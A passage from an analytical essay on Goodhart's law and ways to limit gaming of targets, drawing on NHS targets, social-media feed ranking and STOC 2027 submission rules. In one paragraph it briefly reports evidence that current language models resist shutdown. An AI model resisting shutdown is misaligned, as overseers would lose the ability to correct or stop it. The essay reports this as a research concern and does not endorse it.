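Waiting times also make a good target because patients want shorter waits for their own sake. Back of Mind's *goodhart as epistemologist*, an essay in defence of targets, argues that Goodhart's law was about proxies for things that nobody can observe directly. A thermostat measures and controls the temperature of a room without making temperature a bad measure of warmth. Anyone trying to eliminate smallpox can safely count smallpox cases. Central banks have mostly stopped targeting the money supply, the practice that prompted Goodhart's remark, and now target inflation itself. On this view, when teachers "teach to the test", whoever set the test is at fault for testing the wrong thing.

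This is good advice, but according to the essay it doesn't prevent gaming. The English government targeted something that patients cared about directly, and some hospitals still falsified the figures. The target also left out other things patients cared about, such as keeping their sight.

### What discretion can hide

Where targets look unpromising, institutions can instead trust the judgement of the people who do the work, though Nguyen accepts that unexplained judgement can hide favouritism and incompetence. Back of Mind argues for explicit criteria by putting three questions to people who want universities to admit more women and minorities but oppose quotas. How can they claim to care if they never measure whom a university admits? How can they claim to care if they measure but do nothing about the result? And if they act when the numbers are unsatisfactory, how does that differ from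 a quota?

The essay concedes that the argument is partly a provocation. Its last question does not distinguish between using a number to prompt an investigation and using it to settle the matter. But the first two questions are hard to answer, and they apply equally to a department that says it hires on merit but never examines whom it hires.

Hospitals can fail patients even when staff mean well. In the 1990s, very many children died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. The official inquiry did not blame bad or uncaring people, and Bevan and Hood say the hospital made no attempt to conceal the evidence. A clear standard for deaths would at least have given outsiders a reason to step in sooner. The trade magazine National Health Executive reports a similar argument from the data company Dr Foster, which says wider access to hospital data helped expose poor care at Mid Staffordshire,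 another English hospital trust.

The same Dr Foster report warns that an obsession with targets encourages hospitals to mask problems. Even death rates are an awkward measure, because a single death can change them a lot. If a surgeon loses two patients in a hundred, one more death raises the rate by half. Anecdotal evidence suggests that surgeons whose figures are public avoid high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain from an operation. The star ratings would not have caught the Bristol deaths, because they gave that kind of mortality little or no weight. Bristol is a strong argument for collecting and examining figures, but a much weaker one for rewarding people based on them.

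### Several measures together

If a school judges its teachers half on reading and half on arithmetic, it gives science, art and sport a weight of zero. Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that even a crude measure of a neglected subject can be worth adding. The number of hours spent on art is a poor measure of how well pupils draw, but counting those hours makes a school less likely to abolish art.

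A minimum standard can limit the harm even without an exact measure. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, suppose people can't measure beauty precisely but can tell when it falls below 2. If they maximize happiness while keeping beauty at 2 or above, they get 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, worth 6 in total, compared with 4.25 if they ignore beauty.

More measures don't help if they share a weakness. Testing pupils in ten subjects instead of two does nothing about cheating, and it takes up lesson time. Each new measure also costs money to collect and gives people another rule to exploit, and people who face fifty measures may not know which to work on. The NHS star ratings drew on about fifty, yet researchers found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care. AI developers sometimes train several reward models instead of one, but Neth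 points out that a set of proxies can all miss the same thing.

Combining measures into one score can also mislead. Suppose well-off pupils make up 80 percent of one school and average 70 marks, while its poorer pupils average 50. In another school, well-off pupils make up only 20 percent and average 75, while the poorer pupils average 55. Both groups do better at the second school, but its overall average is lower, at 59 against 66. Manheim cites work which found that separating groups of pupils in this way markedly changed the education rankings of American states.

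He would also include human judgement among the measures. Programmers can tell when a colleague writes fast but sloppy code, which a count of finished tasks would reward. Peer ratings take time away from other work, though, and people may flatter their raters or mark down their rivals.

### Surprise

English hospitals knew when they would be measured, so they brought in extra staff for that period. Random inspection dates make this tactic much less useful, and the rule itself can stay public. The chance of a check can also deter fraud. If a manager gains 1 by misreporting and auditors visit one hospital in ten, a penalty of more than 10 makes honesty the better choice, at least for a manager who goes by the average result. Auditors who spot-checked 41 NHS trusts in 2002 found errors in at least one indicator at 19 trusts but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three, so a system of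 heavy penalties would need a fair way to tell mistakes from fraud.

Manheim considers a more radical form of surprise, in which an organization keeps the measure itself secret. This works best if people understand the goal and the organization uses the measure only once, before the secret gets out. If people understand neither the measure nor the goal, the rewards will seem arbitrary.

Another possibility is to decide part of the measure after the work is done. A dean might announce that she will judge lecturers on publications, citations and colleagues' opinions, but choose the weights at the end of the year and ignore any figure that lecturers have obviously inflated. A lecturer then gains less by splitting one study into three papers. But he learns too late what the dean wanted, and may suspect her of choosing weights that suit her friends. She could let someone outside the department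 choose the weights, or announce in advance that a lottery will set them. A lottery prevents favouritism, but it may give a large weight to an unimportant measure.

Random rules can also help show which measures work best. A university, for example, could assign different measures to its departments at random and compare the results. Manheim supports most of these devices with reasoning and examples, but gives no figures for how much gaming they prevent. His most practical suggestion, which may also be the easiest to carry out, is to ask people before a scheme starts how they would game it. If Facebook had done this, someone might have foreseen the five-word insult. The danger is that managers respond by dictating exactly how people must work. A school that counts classroom hours could also require set hours of lesson planning and of consulting colleagues, but teachers would then lose the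 freedom to decide which of these their own pupils needed.

### Easing off, changing the measure and stopping

People can also weaken the incentive tied to a measure. A salesman who earns a bonus for reaching a fixed number of sales has less reason to bully customers than one who earns more for every sale. But he may stop selling once he reaches the number. English ambulance services aimed for 75 percent and not much higher. Bevan and Hood report strong allegations that some reached the target by moving their depots from the countryside to towns, which left rural patients waiting longer.

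A limit can even worsen the problem it is meant to prevent. Manheim gives the example of a cap on airline crews' working hours. Airlines now have to record those hours, and they try to schedule crews as close to the cap as they can, so some crews may be more tired than before the rule.

Using a measure only as a warning does even less harm. Manheim compares this to a driver hearing a noise from the car engine and knowing that something is wrong but not what. A manager might use performance figures to pair strong workers with struggling ones rather than to decide bonuses. But keeping a measure in this role is hard. Researchers developed a phonics check for English schools to find children who might have trouble reading, and it soon became a way of grading schools and teachers.

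When a measure starts to fail, people can replace it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved the theorem about neglected features, also showed that a changing proxy can in principle lead to the best outcome. At each moment, the proxy should include the feature where slightly more resources would add the most true utility and the feature where slightly fewer would reduce it least. All other features must stay fixed. In the example of happiness and beauty, at 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, a small amount of resources produces four times as much beauty as happiness. People should therefore shift resources towards beauty until the two are equal.

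Neth objects that this requires knowing how much every feature contributes to the true goal in every situation. Anyone who knew that would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a more modest method he calls "chill optimization", in which people pursue the best proxy they can find, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and try to construct a better one. They only need to know whether the true goal is rising or falling. In the same example, people who started at 3 units of each feature and used up their spare resources first would stop at a true utility of about 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64.

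That result holds only if they notice the first decline. The foresters of Prussia and Saxony did not see it until their second crop of spruce, and by then they had replaced whole forests. People may also blame the measure for a decline that has another cause, or keep a failing measure because something else was improving while they used it. Neth adds that institutions may have legal or organizational reasons to continue, as Facebook's reluctance to lose interaction points suggests.

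Neth thinks the method is also plausible for AI systems, if they let people switch them off. There is some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Neth considers this problem easier than finding a perfect proxy for every situation. His method seems best suited to reversible changes whose effects appear quickly.

### A shared mission

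Wilson's partial remedy was a sense of mission. Staff who understand and share an organization's purpose tend to act as its head would in their place, even when no rule covers the case. Manheim thinks a strong enough mission might let an organization do without metrics, though he recommends using both.

The remedy is hardest to apply where people need it most. As Wilson observed, vague goals are hard to turn into a "simple and vivid understanding" of the job, and an organization with very different tasks may not have one mission to share. The evidence is also thin. Manheim cites research by Imran Rasul and colleagues which found that civil servants, including those in Nigeria, were more effective when they had more autonomy. But offices may be given more autonomy because they are already well run, so this doesn't show that removing targets would improve a bad one. A shared mission may also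 not be enough, since the staff at Bristol presumably shared the mission of saving children.

Propper and colleagues suggest that a prominent target may give employees a common purpose when almost everybody agrees that something needs to improve. Long hospital waits had been a national grievance for years, so a shared purpose may help explain why the English targets did less harm than people had feared on the basis of the multitask model. However, the study didn't measure what staff thought of the targets.

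### Other signals for feeds

Social media companies can apply several of these remedies to their feeds. Tom Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), following a workshop with industry and university experts. They found strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back. Adding other signals, such as survey answers and estimates of a post's quality, can retain even more users. One useful sign of quality is approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

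These findings suggest that a platform doesn't always have to choose between its business and its users. The benefits to users are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes in ranking can alter how often people report particular bad experiences, such as harassment, but that typical experiments rarely detect an effect on broader outcomes like well-being. They also found that few people use the controls platforms give them.

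A more ambitious idea is to let users decide which values their feeds should promote. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in two 2025 experiments with American users of X. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues measured. Each user had a weight between −1 and 1 for every value, and the program multiplied each score by its weight and added the results, much as X combines its predicted actions. If a user gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 6 for wealth gets 4 − 3, or 1 point.

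In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two unlabelled versions of their own feed, one in X's usual order and one sorted by a value they held strongly, and had to say which was which. They were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People picked out the feed sorted by caring in 90 percent of trials, but did no better than chance with "respect", meaning not upsetting others.

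In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved only one slider were later able to recognize their feed 73 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who moved several. So the extra control made it harder for people to tell whether the program had done what they asked.

Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the new order of posts had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings do not reflect the values users want to see. This doesn't follow from the correlation alone, because shuffling the posts at random would also give a figure near zero. The better evidence is that people could recognize their own feeds and tended to choose weights that matched their questionnaire answers.

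But the experiments tested whether people could recognize a feed, not whether they would rather use it. Each participant had only one session, and all the posts had already passed through X's engagement ranking. *Alexandria* (2025), which describes a browser extension offering 78 values, reports that participants with the full library promoted or demoted about half of them on average. Because these people had joined a study of the controls, Cunningham and colleagues' finding about ordinary users is probably a better guide to demand for control on a platform.

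Epstein's worry about echo chambers also applies here, because someone who turns tolerance down and tradition up may stop seeing anything that challenges him. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far each user can move a value from the population's typical level, so that nobody can filter it out completely. A platform could also look for posts that express opposing values but appeal to many different people. Both ideas would give users somewhat less of what they asked for, and the experiments tested neither.

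### A conference asks authors to explain themselves

Theoretical computer scientists are trying to repair a measure of their own. A paper at STOC, one of their leading conferences, counts heavily towards a career. A proof about an important problem used to be good evidence that its authors understood the subject, because they could hardly have found it otherwise. The programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write such papers without understanding them.

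The committee has adopted experimental rules for the 2027 conference. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, so a careless paper can hurt its authors' reputations even if the committee rejects it. Each paper also needs a video of an author explaining the work. The rules let both authors and reviewers use AI, so they target a lack of understanding rather than AI use itself.

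The limit of five submissions per author has not kept the total down. The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and in November 2026 the public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665. There might have been even more without the rules, but nobody can tell, because the committee introduced them for everyone at once while AI was improving quickly. The limit restrains only people who would have sent six or more, and it could encourage some authors to send five, much as airlines schedule crews up to the legal limit.

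Nobody has yet reported whether the videos separate authors who understand their papers from those who don't. A video should be harder to fake than a manuscript, but an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote. Live questions would be a stricter test. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes a related proposal in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026). A group of theory faculty urge hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. This would take a committee much longer than counting papers, but a candidate would gain little by splitting one study into three papers.
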